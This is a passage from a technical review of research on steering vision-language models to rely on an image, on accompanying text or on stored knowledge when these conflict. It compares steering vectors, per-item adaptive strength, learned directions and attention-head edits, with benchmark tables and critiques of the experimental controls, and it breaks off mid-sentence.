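The steering vector $s_\ell$ is therefore as long as the average hidden state in the text-instruction runs, which makes adding it a large edit. If a hidden state has the same length as $s_\ell$ and is perpendicular to it, adding $s_\ell$ turns the hidden state by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. Zhang and colleagues add the vector to all tokens at one chosen layer at each generation step to steer towards the text, or subtract it to steer towards the image.

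The direction can be computed from few examples. Steering LLaVA-OneVision-7B towards the image produced image-based answers on 56.0% of MC2 when the direction came from 25 items per question type, compared with 57.1% when it came from 250. Zhang and colleagues also computed directions from one question type and applied them to the whole benchmark. The results ranged from 53.4% to 59.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steered towards text, they ranged from 47.4% with a direction from counting to 70.0% with one from sentiment, compared with 35.4% without steering. Most of the test items belonged to other question types, so the direction isn't specific to one type.

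### Steering compared with prompting

The table shows the percentage of MC2 answers that matched the target source. Chain-of-thought prompts include an instruction to work through intermediate steps, and few-shot prompts include four worked examples.

| Model | Target | No edit | Instruction | Chain of thought | Few-shot | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 35.4 | 37.7 | 55.6 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
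| InternVL3-8B | Text | 20.9 | 31.6 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image | 15.3 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 17.2 | 48.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Image | 37.5 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 49.8 | 57.1 |

Steering moved every model furthest, but it beat the best prompt by more than five points only for Qwen2-VL-7B. Some of the baselines are also uncertain. LLaVA-OneVision-7B starts at 37.5% here but at 20.9% in the main evaluation of preferences. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the detailed results under the image and text instructions are identical for every question type. This suggests a copying error, so the 37.7% for the text instruction may be wrong.

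Instructions can also have a much larger effect than the table shows. InternVL3-14B followed the image on 45.8% of items without an instruction and on 88.2% with one. Zhang and colleagues compare steering against prompting but not against random directions of the same length, which is an important control for such a large edit.

They varied the strength by multiplying the steering vector by factors from 0.125 to 3. LLaVA-OneVision-7B did best at a factor of 1, where 57.1% of its answers followed the text. That share fell to 32.6% at 1.5 and 3.9% at 2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept improving up to 1.5, where the share was 76.0%, and then fell to 7.8% at 3. Too strong an edit produces repetitive or meaningless replies, which match neither source. A factor of 1, which matches the length of the average hidden state, is thus a workable starting point, but it was close to the limit for LLaVA-OneVision-7B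 and well short of the best setting for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Results beyond MC2

PhD is a set of questions about images that come with irrelevant or misleading text. Zhang and colleagues tested steering towards the image on samples from this set. With misleading text, steering raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 6.0 to 18.4%, compared with 13.3% for chain-of-thought prompting. With irrelevant text, accuracy rose from 27.6 to 36.1%, compared with 34.5% for prompting with an instruction. LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved by similar amounts, but steering beat few-shot prompting by only 1.5 and 1.3 points. Both models still got more than four out of five questions wrong when the text was misleading.

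The gains also varied by question type. On attribute questions with misleading text, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 10.0% with or without steering, but 14.5% with an instruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single vector cannot capture the fine details of every item.

They report that steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the image gave accuracies of 62.3% on mathematics with diagrams (MathVista), 76.6% on counting (TallyQA) and 53.2% on spatial relations (VSR). These were 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than when the model was instructed to use the image. They also steered it towards the text when it translated captions between English and Turkish, to keep it from adding objects that appear only in the picture. This raised scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 0.75 and 0.91 points compared with an instruction. The model wasn't tested without both steering and special prompting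 in these comparisons, so they don't show whether steering improved on its normal performance.

In each of these tasks, Zhang and colleagues expect one source, the image or the text, to help. Testing for side effects would also require steering the model towards the image on questions that only the text can answer. The strength experiment shows when replies break down, but not whether weaker steering makes the model worse at using the other source.

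### Setting the strength for each item

In *AMPS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) address the problem of steering every item with the same strength. They took 100 items on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially favoured one source and steered it towards the other with increasing strength. Moderate steering changed many answers. Stronger steering eventually made replies nonsensical, repetitive or empty, but the strength at which this happened differed between items. Items with a sharp conflict between the sources broke down more easily, while others barely responded to weak steering. Any single strength is therefore too strong for some items and too weak for others.

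AMPS (Adaptive Modality Preference Steering) estimates how much each source contributes to the model's prediction. The vectors that attention heads compare are called keys, and those they average are called values. Huang and colleagues add random noise to the keys and values of the image tokens and measure the loss $L$, the cross-entropy between the model's output probabilities with and without the noise. They then compute how steeply this loss changes as the noisy vectors change, and repeat the process for the text tokens. The contribution of source $m$ is an average over three noise samples:

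$$C_m = \text{average of } \frac{\|\nabla L\|^2}{L}, \qquad r = \frac{C_{\text{image}}}{C_{\text{image}} + C_{\text{text}}}$$

The ratio $r$ is the image's share of the total contribution. A higher value means that the prediction is more sensitive to the image tokens. Huang and colleagues compare it with the average $\bar r$ for the same question type and use the difference to scale the steering vector for that item:

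$$v = (1+\gamma)(h^{\text{image}} - h^{\text{text}}), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \beta\,\frac{r-\bar r}{\bar r}$$

Here $h^{\text{image}}$ and $h^{\text{text}}$ are the hidden states under the two instructions, and $\beta$ controls how much the strength varies. If $\bar r$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1, an item with $r = 0.6$ gets 2.2 times the difference between the hidden states, and an item with $r = 0.4$ gets 1.8 times. With a positive $\beta$, AMPS pushes harder towards the image where the image already contributes more than usual, because Huang and colleagues treat the contribution as a sign of how strong an edit the item can tolerate.

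Computing $r$ for every question is too slow, so a small two-layer network is trained to predict $v$ from the model's hidden state when neither instruction is given. During generation, the network's output is multiplied by an overall strength $\alpha$ and goes into layer 14. This adds about 3% to the running time.

The most informative comparison is with learn-to-steer, an earlier method that also trains a network to predict a vector for each input but doesn't scale the vector by contribution. The table gives the percentage of MC2 answers that followed the target source.

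| Model | Target | No edit | Learn-to-steer | AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image | 14.2 | 16.1 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Image | 12.7 | 19.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Image | 33.6 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image | 42.0 | 54.0 | 73.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text | 82.9 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Text | 85.2 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Text | 66.5 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 57.6 | 78.7 | 80.2 |

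AMPS gained most when it steered models towards the image. The LLaVA models already followed the text so often that steering them towards it could not help much. Without steering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text on 57.6% of items in the AMPS results but on 35.4% in Zhang and colleagues' results, so scores from the two works are not directly comparable.

Part of the gain may come from stronger steering overall. When $r$ equals the average, the formula doubles the difference between the hidden states, whereas learn-to-steer uses it unscaled, so a comparison at the same $\alpha$ would not separate the benefit of adapting to each item from the effect of a larger edit. Huang and colleagues partly address this by varying $\alpha$, and find that AMPS works over a wider range and degrades less when steering is excessive. Shuffling the scaling factors between items would isolate the benefit of adaptation,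 because the average strength would stay the same. Huang and colleagues also trained the network on all the samples they had collected, so it may have seen some of the test items. Their experiments cover only MC2, since they set out to control preference rather than improve performance on other tasks.

### When the order of the sources changes

The printed examples from MC2 always place the photograph before the passage. *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order matters. The researchers kept an instruction to answer from the attachment at the start and the question at the end, and changed only the order of the attachment and a description that contradicted it. The attachment was a photograph for three models and a speech recording for the other three.

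In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers matched the attachment more often when it came last, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. On one set of photographs, Idefics3-8B's answers matched the image 66.9% of the time when it came first and 95.0% when it came last. With unrelated text, swapping the order had a smaller effect that varied in direction. A low Vision Ratio on MC2 may therefore reflect the position of the photograph as well as a preference for text.

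In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) found even larger effects with documents. They gave 13 models two conflicting passages, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. On ConflictQA, one of their two datasets, eight models switched their overall preference when the order of the passages changed. Three models transcribed the pictures almost perfectly, so poor reading is unlikely to explain the results.

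Lee and colleagues then tried steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a misleading picture and a text passage that supported the correct answer. They took the difference of means between runs in which the model followed the text and runs in which it followed the picture, instead of using contrasting instructions. They computed a separate direction for each order and tested the directions on held-out items.

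The table gives their preference scores converted to the same scale as the Vision Ratio. The last column gives the percentage of all items on which the model followed the picture, averaged over both orders. An answer counts only if the model gives it in all three attempts.

| Steering strength towards text | Picture's share, picture first | Picture's share, text first | Picture followed, average |
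|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.7% | 88.9% | 42.28% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 90.3% | 40.07% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 82.5% | 34.55% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 80.0% | 30.15% |

Stronger steering reduced how often the model followed misleading pictures, from an average of 42.28% to 30.15%. But it also made the model more sensitive to whether the picture or the text came first, and the difference between the two orders grew from 58 to 73 points. When the picture came first, the model already favoured the text, and steering made that bias much stronger. When the text came first, the model still favoured the misleading picture, even at the highest steering strength.

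### Why a changed preference isn't robustness

A simple model shows why. Suppose the model follows the picture rather than the text with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = b + c$ when the picture comes last and $z = b - c$ when it comes first. Here $b$ is the overall preference for the picture and $c$ is the effect of order. Shares of 88.9% with the picture last and 30.7% with it first correspond to $b = 0.63$ and $c = 1.45$. If a steering vector changed only $b$ and brought it to 0, the shares would be 81% and 19%, and the model would still usually follow whichever source came last. Making the model robust to order requires reducing $c$. In the experiment, the gap between the orders grew, so steering did more than change $b$.

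Using both sources equally isn't enough to make a model robust either, because one source may be wrong. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,620 examples, many of which paired a question with a misleading picture of text and trained the model to give the true answer. When a picture was the only evidence, the fine-tuned model followed misleading pictures less often (83.3%, down from 92.9%) and reliable ones more often (83.9%, up from 80.4%). This is more useful than a general shift away from pictures.

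Fine-tuning did less to reduce the order effect. With two conflicting passages, the picture's share fell from 86.9 to 76.0% when the text came first, but rose only from 15.5 to 16.5% when the picture came first. A prompt asking the model to consider both sources reduced the effect more, bringing the shares to 72.8 and 41.2%, respectively. But the same prompt made GPT-5.4 less balanced between the two sources, raising the picture's share from 50.9 to 85.6% in one order and from 81.7 to 90.2% in the other.

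A preference direction can still help if something else decides which source to trust. Zhang and colleagues degraded either the image or the passage in each of 200 MC2 items, leaving only one reliable source. To identify it for each item, they removed each source in turn and checked which removal lowered the probability of the model's answer more. This test picked the reliable source 85.3% of the time. Steering towards the source it picked raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.2%, compared with 62.7% when they told the method which source was reliable.

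### Reliance or obedience

Zhang and colleagues compare two runs that differ only in the instruction. The direction they find may therefore control how much the model draws on each source, or it may only encode which source the user requested. Models do seem to encode the request, since *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) reports attention heads that promote answers about the requested modality.

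To find its direction, the method depends on the model following instructions about which source to use. It fails on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's poor response to such instructions. Yet this model strongly favours text, with a Vision Ratio of 13.4%, so something in it must produce that preference, even though contrasting instructions don't reveal it.

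Steering often moves answers further than an instruction does, but this may be because it acts like an exaggerated instruction, not because the direction controls something deeper. The scaling makes the steering vector as long as a hidden state, which is probably much longer than the difference a real instruction produces. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the prompt tells the model to prioritise the text if the sources disagree. The model answers from the photograph anyway, and follows the instruction only after steering.

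They also show that steering towards text increases attention to the text in later layers more than an instruction does. This is evidence that the edit changes which information the answer position receives. But it comes from a single item, and it doesn't rule out obedience, because a model that obeys an instruction to use the text may also attend to the text more.

The noise test in AMPS gives better evidence about what instructions do. Huang and colleagues found that instructions to use the image or the text increased that source's contribution to the prediction. Instructions therefore change the model's reliance on each source, in the sense of how sensitive its answer is to that source. Running the same test on steered models, with no instruction in the prompt, would show whether steering along the direction has the same effect.

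Lee and colleagues found a direction that shifts preference without using contrasting instructions, by comparing groups that differ in the answers the model gave. But the groups also contain different items, so the direction may partly reflect what makes some passages more convincing than others. The case for a shared control over reliance would be stronger if directions from instructions and from answers pointed almost the same way in the same model.

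A model can also be told to trust one source and still rely on the other. When Li, Wang and colleagues told vision-language models to prioritise the image in a conflict, the order effect remained between 89 and 145% of its original size. Order therefore affects which source a model relies on even when the instruction stays the same. One way to test the direction is to give no instruction about which source to use, change only the order, and check whether the hidden state's component along the direction changes with the source the model follows. If the direction represents only the user's request, that component should stay about the same.

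## A learned direction for following the image or stored knowledge

The preference direction found from contrasting instructions applies when an image and a text passage in the same prompt disagree. A prompt can also conflict with facts the model stored in its weights during training. Minder and colleagues found a single direction in text-only models that controls whether the model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge, and they learned it by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. Li and colleagues adapted the method to pictures that conflict with stored knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert.

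### Context against stored knowledge in text-only models

Minder and colleagues argue that when a context contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the model has to retrieve the stored answer, extract the answer from the context, and choose between them. They designed a task called controllable context sensitivity to study this choice, with prompts like the earlier one that gives London as the capital of France. An example counts as correct only if the model answers "London" when told to use the context and "Paris" when told to ignore it. Pair accuracy is the share of examples that are correct.

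They needed a model that makes the choice reliably before they could locate it, so they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model from Meta, on 2,048 examples. They then copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But when they decoded the hidden states layer by layer, the context's answer had a low probability until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and later layers retrieve the answer from it.

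### Swapping one component between two runs

Minder and colleagues looked for the direction in the last token's hidden state after layer 16. They again use pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction. One gives the source run, with hidden state $h_s$, and the other the target run, with hidden state $h_t$. Given a trial direction $u$ of length one, they clamp the target's component along $u$ to its value in the source run:

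$$\tilde h_t = h_t + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t)\,u$$

If $u$ carries the choice of source, the target run should now give the source run's answer, $a_s$. The loss over $N$ pairs of prompts measures how far it falls short:

$$J(u) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\big(a_{s_n} \mid t_n, \tilde h_{t_n}\big)$$

Here $t_n$ is the target prompt, and gradient descent adjusts $u$ to reduce the loss. The training pairs include swaps in both directions, so $u$ has to be able to steer the model both towards the context and away from it.

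Once they have $u$, they can steer the model without a second run or an instruction. They clamp the component along $u$ to 6 to make the model follow the context and to −6 to make it follow stored knowledge. This gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with instructions. The same direction also worked in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been trained on the task. Its pair accuracy reached 73%, far higher than with instructions, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have created the direction.

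The models also seem to set this component themselves. Minder and colleagues measured the distance between the component's average values under the two instructions in several versions of Llama-3.1, some of them fine-tuned. Across these versions, the distance had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy, so the component carries the user's request, at least in models that comply with it. The correlation doesn't show whether the component also follows the model's choice when the prompt contains no request.

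Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B gave similar results, each with its own direction and strengths. Gemma used a strength of 150 for context and −100 for stored knowledge. Mistral used −5 for context and 5 for stored knowledge, with the signs reversed because its learned direction pointed the other way. A strength that works in one model therefore can't be reused in another.

Control was also better when the model could copy the answer from the context. Given the expression (5 + 1)/2, models generally did better when the context stated a false result for the whole expression than when it changed only the value of 5 + 1, which left the model to do the division. Pictures pose the same difficulty because they rarely contain the answer in words.

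A direction that steers a model effectively may be only part of the mechanism. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports two directions that affect how far text-only models answer from their context. One is derived from the model's behaviour, and the other is the difference between mean activations with and without a context. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their cosine similarity was 0.146, so they share about 2% of their variance ($0.146^2$). The researchers added one direction while continuously removing the other from the residual stream. The added direction kept its effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, removing the other direction had already raised the score, which left less room for improvement.

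### Redrawing the picture from the last layer

A direction that makes a model follow a picture is useful only if the model has correctly perceived what the picture shows. Li and colleagues describe two failures that suggest different causes. In one, a model receives a picture of a horse with an abnormal number of legs and answers "4". It may have failed to perceive the legs correctly, or perceived them and answered from stored knowledge. In the other, the model is told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red shell and asked the shell's colour. It answers "red", an error that poor perception can't explain.

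To test whether the visual information survives, they try to redraw the picture from the model's hidden states. They pass the image tokens from after the last layer through a small six-layer transformer and use its output to guide an image generator. They train the transformer and the generator only on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and keep the vision-language model frozen. A system trained this way is unlikely to draw an extra leg unless the hidden states contain information about it.

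The test pictures show animals with the wrong number of legs. Three small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, scored close to zero when asked about them. But when two people counted the legs in the reconstructions, they found the altered number in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 97.8% for each of the other two models. The reconstructions lost most of the fine texture, but on four measures of image similarity they were closer to the altered pictures than to ordinary pictures of the same animals. In smaller tests of 50 pictures per attribute, the reconstructions preserved altered colours, sizes and weights in 92 to 98% of cases.

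The image comes before the question in these prompts, so its tokens can't take information from the question. Any information about the legs in the last layer must have come through the image tokens of earlier layers, which the answer position could attend to. The test therefore makes it unlikely that the encoder discarded the evidence.

Redrawing five legs is weaker evidence that the model represented the number of legs, because the generator only has to put each leg in its place and the human annotators do the counting. A model could preserve every leg and still fail to count them. Its answer of "four" might then come from stored knowledge because no competing number reached the answer position. This problem is smaller for colour, because a person and a model both only have to name what is visible.

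### WhatIfVis and pair accuracy

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, WhatIfVis, from 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge. Roughly half of its questions are spatial or temporal, about what surrounds or characterises something. The rest concern size (773 items), number (390), colour (282) and weight (67). In some of the weight pictures, a pencil outweighs a basketball on a balance. Each picture comes with a sentence that makes the same claim.

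Some of its pictures come from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which describes an earlier way of steering between an image and stored knowledge. That paper's steering vector is the difference in activations between two prompts that accompany the same picture, such as one of a blue strawberry. One prompt is a question about the colour of "this" strawberry, and the other is about the colour of "most" strawberries. Adding the vector to the last token's hidden state changes which kind of answer the model favours. But the two questions have different correct answers, since most strawberries are red even if the one in the picture is blue. The vector may therefore reflect the change of question as well as a switch between the image and stored knowledge.

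WhatIfVis keeps the question fixed and changes only the instruction, either "Consider only the image to answer the question" or "Ignore the image to answer the question". The main version of pair accuracy compares the probabilities that the model gives to two candidate answers. An item counts as correct only if both of these hold:

$$p(\text{image answer} \mid \text{consider}) > p(\text{stored answer} \mid \text{consider})$$
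$$p(\text{stored answer} \mid \text{ignore}) > p(\text{image answer} \mid \text{ignore})$$

For the Eiffel Tower, "desert" must be more probable than a cityscape under the first instruction and less probable under the second. A model that ignores the instruction ranks the answers the same way both times and scores 0%, however accurately it recognizes images. A model that chose at random each time would score 25%. The measure therefore tests whether the model can switch sources on request, which a high rate of following the image would not show.

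### From a fine-tuned model back to the original

Li and colleagues followed Minder and colleagues' procedure for finding the direction. They fine-tuned six models, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, on 1,136 spatial and temporal items, because the original models switched sources on too few items for patching to be informative. The training items did not cover colour, size, number or weight, so those four attributes test whether the result generalises.

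In each fine-tuned model, they patched the attention outputs at the last token between a "consider" run and an "ignore" run. Patching a fairly narrow band of middle to upper layers was enough to change which answer the model favoured. The widest band, in Qwen3.5-4B, covered 12 layers, from 10 to 21. They then learned a unit vector using the same swap and loss as the text-only method.

Finally, they gave the original model, without fine-tuning or instructions, only the picture and the question. They clamped its component along the learned vector to one value for following the image and another for following stored knowledge. They tuned these values separately for each model on spatial and temporal validation items.

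As mentioned earlier, the six original models averaged a pair accuracy of 14.7% with instructions and 37.7% with steering instead. The fine-tuned models reached 52.7% with instructions. Steering improved all six models, by between 14.4 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 34.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Relearning the vector from different random starting points barely changed the results.

Li and colleagues also report how often each instruction, or each setting of the vector, produced the wanted answer. Subtracting the pair accuracy from each of those rates gives the share of items on which only that instruction or setting succeeded.

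| Model and control | Switched correctly | Image answer both times | Stored answer both times | Switched the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, instructions | 14.7% | 31.0% | 54.2% | 0.1% |
| Original, steering | 37.7% | 17.0% | 39.9% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned, instructions | 52.7% | 9.8% | 35.7% | 1.8% |

The original models preferred the same answer under both instructions on about 85% of items. Steering reduced this to 57%, but it also produced reversed answers, which were almost absent before. On those items, the image setting favoured the stored answer and the stored-knowledge setting favoured the image. Even after fine-tuning, the model gave the stored answer under both instructions on more than a third of items.

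### What the random projection controls for

As a control, Li and colleagues clamped the component along a random direction at the same layers and with the same strengths, which scored 5.9%. They conclude that a random direction disrupts the model, because the original models scored 14.7%. But the prompts differ. The original models were told which source to use, whereas in the random test only the clamped value differed between the two runs. An edit with no effect would make those runs identical and score 0%, so a score of 5.9% isn't evidence of damage.

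The learned vector scored 31.8 points higher than the random-direction control, which shows that the choice of direction matters. The comparison may somewhat favour the learned vector, because the strengths were tuned for it. Tuning them for each random direction would make the test stricter.

### Results under a stricter scorer and by attribute

Under a stricter scorer, the model had to produce its own answer, which is harder than preferring one of two supplied answers, and its reply had to match the expected wording for both sources. Mean pair accuracy was 8.2% for the original models, 17.9% with steering and 35.9% after fine-tuning. Some replies failed only on wording, since "emerald" doesn't match "green". Minder and colleagues used a similar matching rule for their 73% on the original Llama. The items differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that this kind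 of direction gives much weaker control over pictures than over text.

Results also depended heavily on the attribute. The original models' pair accuracy on pictures was 32.8% for colour and 20.8% for spatial and temporal questions, but only 2.8% for number and 0.5% for weight. Size fell in between. The models leaned towards the image on colour and size, but towards stored knowledge on the other three attributes.

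Fine-tuning brought scores on colour questions, and on spatial and temporal questions, close to 80%. Scores on number questions rose from almost zero but stayed lower, and scores on weight questions barely changed. The gains from steering followed the same order. The large improvement on colour is good evidence of generalisation, because neither the fine-tuning nor the search for the vector used colour items. The weight result is harder to interpret because there are only 67 items and they require an extra inference. The model has to detect which way the balance tilts, infer which object is heavier, and give an answer that contradicts its stored knowledge. A vector that selects between the image and stored knowledge can't help much if the model hasn't inferred the answer from the image.

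### The same claim as a picture and as a sentence

Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with matching sentences in place of the images. The original models' mean pair accuracy was 43.4%, almost three times their score on images. Nearly all of the difference came from the instruction to use the evidence, which the models followed in 73.9% of cases when the evidence was a sentence but only 45.7% when it was an image. They followed the instruction to ignore the evidence in 69.5% of cases with sentences and 68.9% with images.

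The models could therefore ignore an image about as well as a sentence, but they were much worse at answering from the image. Steering narrowed the overall gap to 15.6 points, with pair accuracies of 37.7% for images and 53.3% for sentences, mostly by improving results on images. Fine-tuning improved results on both but widened the gap to 33.6 points.

In all three families, the larger model had the larger gap between sentences and pictures. In Qwen3.5, the gap grew from 18.0 points in the 4-billion-parameter model to 55.8 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Larger models don't necessarily use pictures less well, because the gap also grows if their ability to follow sentences improves faster.

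Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours sentences. In one example, the sentence states that the Eiffel Tower is surrounded by an iceberg, and the model has to complete "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by". The model can copy the answer from the sentence, which it can't do with a picture. The original models' pair accuracy on four of the attributes shows how much this may matter.

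| Attribute | Image | Sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 32.8% | 49.1% | 16.3 points |
| Spatial and temporal | 20.8% | 50.0% | 29.2 points |
| Weight | 0.5% | 29.2% | 28.7 points |
| Number | 2.8% | 60.4% | 57.6 points |

The difference is smallest for colour, which a model can read directly from the picture, and largest for number, which it has to work out. Li and colleagues attribute this variation to how accessible the visual evidence is, rather than to the model's later choice between the image and stored knowledge. This is somewhat at odds with their broader conclusion that the models have the evidence but fail to use it. For number in particular, the models may fail mostly because they struggle to extract the answer from the picture.

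A fairer test would make the text as demanding as the picture. For example, a passage could describe an animal's legs one by one without giving the total. If the models still followed the passage much more often than the picture, that would be better evidence of a specific weakness in using images.

### Dependence on fine-tuning and the missing test of side effects

Finding the vector requires labelled conflict items and a fine-tuned copy of the model. Anyone with both could instead use the fine-tuned copy, which scored 15 points higher than steering. The vector's advantage is that it leaves the original weights unchanged and can be adjusted for each question without rewriting the prompt.

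The need for fine-tuning also limits what the experiment shows about the original models. The vector changes their answers, so their later layers must respond to it, but they may not normally use it to choose between sources. Li and colleagues claim only that the vector can control the choice, not that the original models were already steerable. For text, Minder and colleagues make the stronger suggestion that the direction is fundamental to how models choose. They support this by showing that, in different versions of a model, the component along the direction differs between the two instructions. Measuring this component in the original vision-language models, with pictures and instructions but no steering, would help settle whether the image direction plays the same role.

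A single vector may also be too simple. Both groups used one dimension because there are two options, following the image or following stored knowledge, but the second direction found in text-only models is a reason to test larger subspaces. Extra dimensions might close some of the 15-point gap between steering and fine-tuning, though they would also make the edit more likely to change unrelated information.

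Li and colleagues report no test of general abilities. WhatIfVis asks for short answers to questions on which the picture and stored knowledge disagree, so it doesn't test whether steering harms longer descriptions, ordinary reasoning or answers to questions without a conflict. Minder and colleagues likewise leave for future work whether their direction affects other behaviour, such as following instructions. Steering towards stored knowledge is risky when the model has no stored answer. If someone asks for the colour of a particular parked car, for example, steering the model away from the picture might lead it to guess.

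## Attention heads that favour the image or the text

The directions described so far act on the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many components. Researchers can also edit the attention heads that bring image and text information to the position where the answer forms. Patching traced the choice between the image and stored knowledge to a band of layers. Each of those layers typically has 8 to 32 heads, and perhaps only a few of them affect the choice.

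### What a head adds to the residual stream

At the last position, head $i$ takes a value vector $v_j^{(i)}$ from each token $j$ and multiplies it by the attention weight $A_j^{(i)}$ for that token. A matrix $W^{(i)}$ then converts the sum to the width of the residual stream:

$$o_i = W^{(i)} \sum_j A_j^{(i)} v_j^{(i)}, \qquad a = \sum_i o_i$$

The layer adds $a$, the sum of its heads' outputs, to the hidden state. Because each head's output is a sum over tokens, it splits into an image part and a text part, and a researcher can weaken the image part without changing the text part. Simpler edits scale the head's whole output or set it to zero.

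Editing a direction and editing a head have different side effects. Suppose two heads add 2 and 1 to the component along a direction $u$. Ablating $u$ removes all 3 and leaves every other direction unchanged. Zeroing one head removes only that head's share, but it also removes everything the head wrote in other directions. A head can also matter without writing along $u$, if its output determines where later heads attend. Finding the heads can help explain how a direction gets its content.

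### Router heads and promotion heads

Hua and colleagues pair a photograph with a caption that names something else, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They then ask the model what either the image or the caption shows, and give it five possible answers that include both labels. Four models with about 7 billion parameters nearly always did worse than when they were given only the requested source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost more accuracy when reporting the caption, while Qwen2.5-VL had trouble reporting the image on two of the five datasets.

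To find the heads that control which source Qwen2.5-VL answers from, Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head at a time, at the last prompt token, by a factor $\alpha$ between −10 and 10. They did this on 100 mismatched image-caption pairs from the Pascal VOC dataset, once with a question about the image and once with a question about the caption. Raising $\alpha$ for a router head makes the model answer from the requested source more often, whether that is the image or the caption. Raising it for an image-promotion head produces more image answers even when the question is about the caption, and a caption-promotion head has the opposite effect. Many heads gave noisy curves, so they report only the heads with the clearest trends or the largest gains.

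They then set $\alpha$ to 10 for one head of each type and tested each one on all five datasets. The table gives accuracy without the edit and the change in percentage points with it.

| Source requested | Dataset | No edit | Router head | Image-promotion head | Caption-promotion head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Pascal VOC | 91.7% | +3.5 | +4.6 | −18.3 |
| Image | CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | +9.9 | +12.9 | −9.7 |
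| Image | CIFAR-100 | 31.4% | +9.1 | +10.1 | −7.0 |
| Image | ImageNet100 | 88.3% | +3.0 | +4.5 | −18.0 |
| Image | CUB-Color | 59.4% | +1.4 | +3.7 | −19.1 |
| Caption | Pascal VOC | 86.0% | +6.3 | −31.0 | +10.3 |
| Caption | CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | −0.2 | −7.7 | +1.0 |
| Caption | CIFAR-100 | 98.4% | −0.8 | −9.4 | +0.4 |
| Caption | ImageNet100 | 86.6% | +1.6 | −18.6 | +8.6 |
| Caption | CUB-Color | 78.1% | −4.9 | −34.6 | +17.5 |

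Pascal VOC is a weak test because Hua and colleagues chose the heads on it, partly for the size of the gain. On the other four datasets, both promotion heads kept their roles, but with large losses on the other source. On CUB-Color, which tests bird colours, the image-promotion head gained 3.7 points on images and lost 34.6 on captions. Amplifying a promotion head mostly shifts the model's bias towards one source.

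The router head is more useful in principle because it could improve both kinds of report. It improved image reports on all four new datasets, but its effect on caption reports ranged from −4.9 to +1.6 points. The two CIFAR datasets had almost no room for improvement on captions. With the router head amplified tenfold, the model still got more than half of the CIFAR image questions wrong.

Hua and colleagues also connect the heads to the hidden states that a subspace edit would change. They sorted hidden states from conflict items into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the image labels and the caption labels. Across models, datasets and requests, the gap between these two scores at the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.94. Amplifying the image-promotion head made the clusters match the image labels better, relative to the caption labels, on every dataset. The head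 therefore changes both the final answer and how prominent each source is in the residual stream.

### Heads for visual evidence and heads for stored knowledge

In Hua and colleagues' task, both sources are in the prompt, and the question names one of them. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) study conflicts between a picture and the model's stored knowledge, with a prompt that doesn't say which to use. They show the model an unusual picture, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and have it continue the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Knowledge from text training favours "moon", while the picture supports "sun". They used GPT-4o to generate several words of each kind for each picture. From these, they chose the knowledge-based word to which the tested model gave the highest probability without the picture, and the picture-based word to which it gave the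 highest probability with the picture.

They test LLaVA-NeXT-7B and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on more than 430 items each. To find the heads, they apply the logit lens to each head's output at the last token, multiplying it by the model's final vocabulary matrix to see which words it favours. They count how often the stored word scores higher than the visual word, then select the 20 heads that most often favour the stored word and the 20 that most often favour the visual word. Both groups lie mainly in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the visual heads give 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the stored-knowledge heads and 22% for the average head.

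The edit changes both groups at once, with a single strength $\lambda$:

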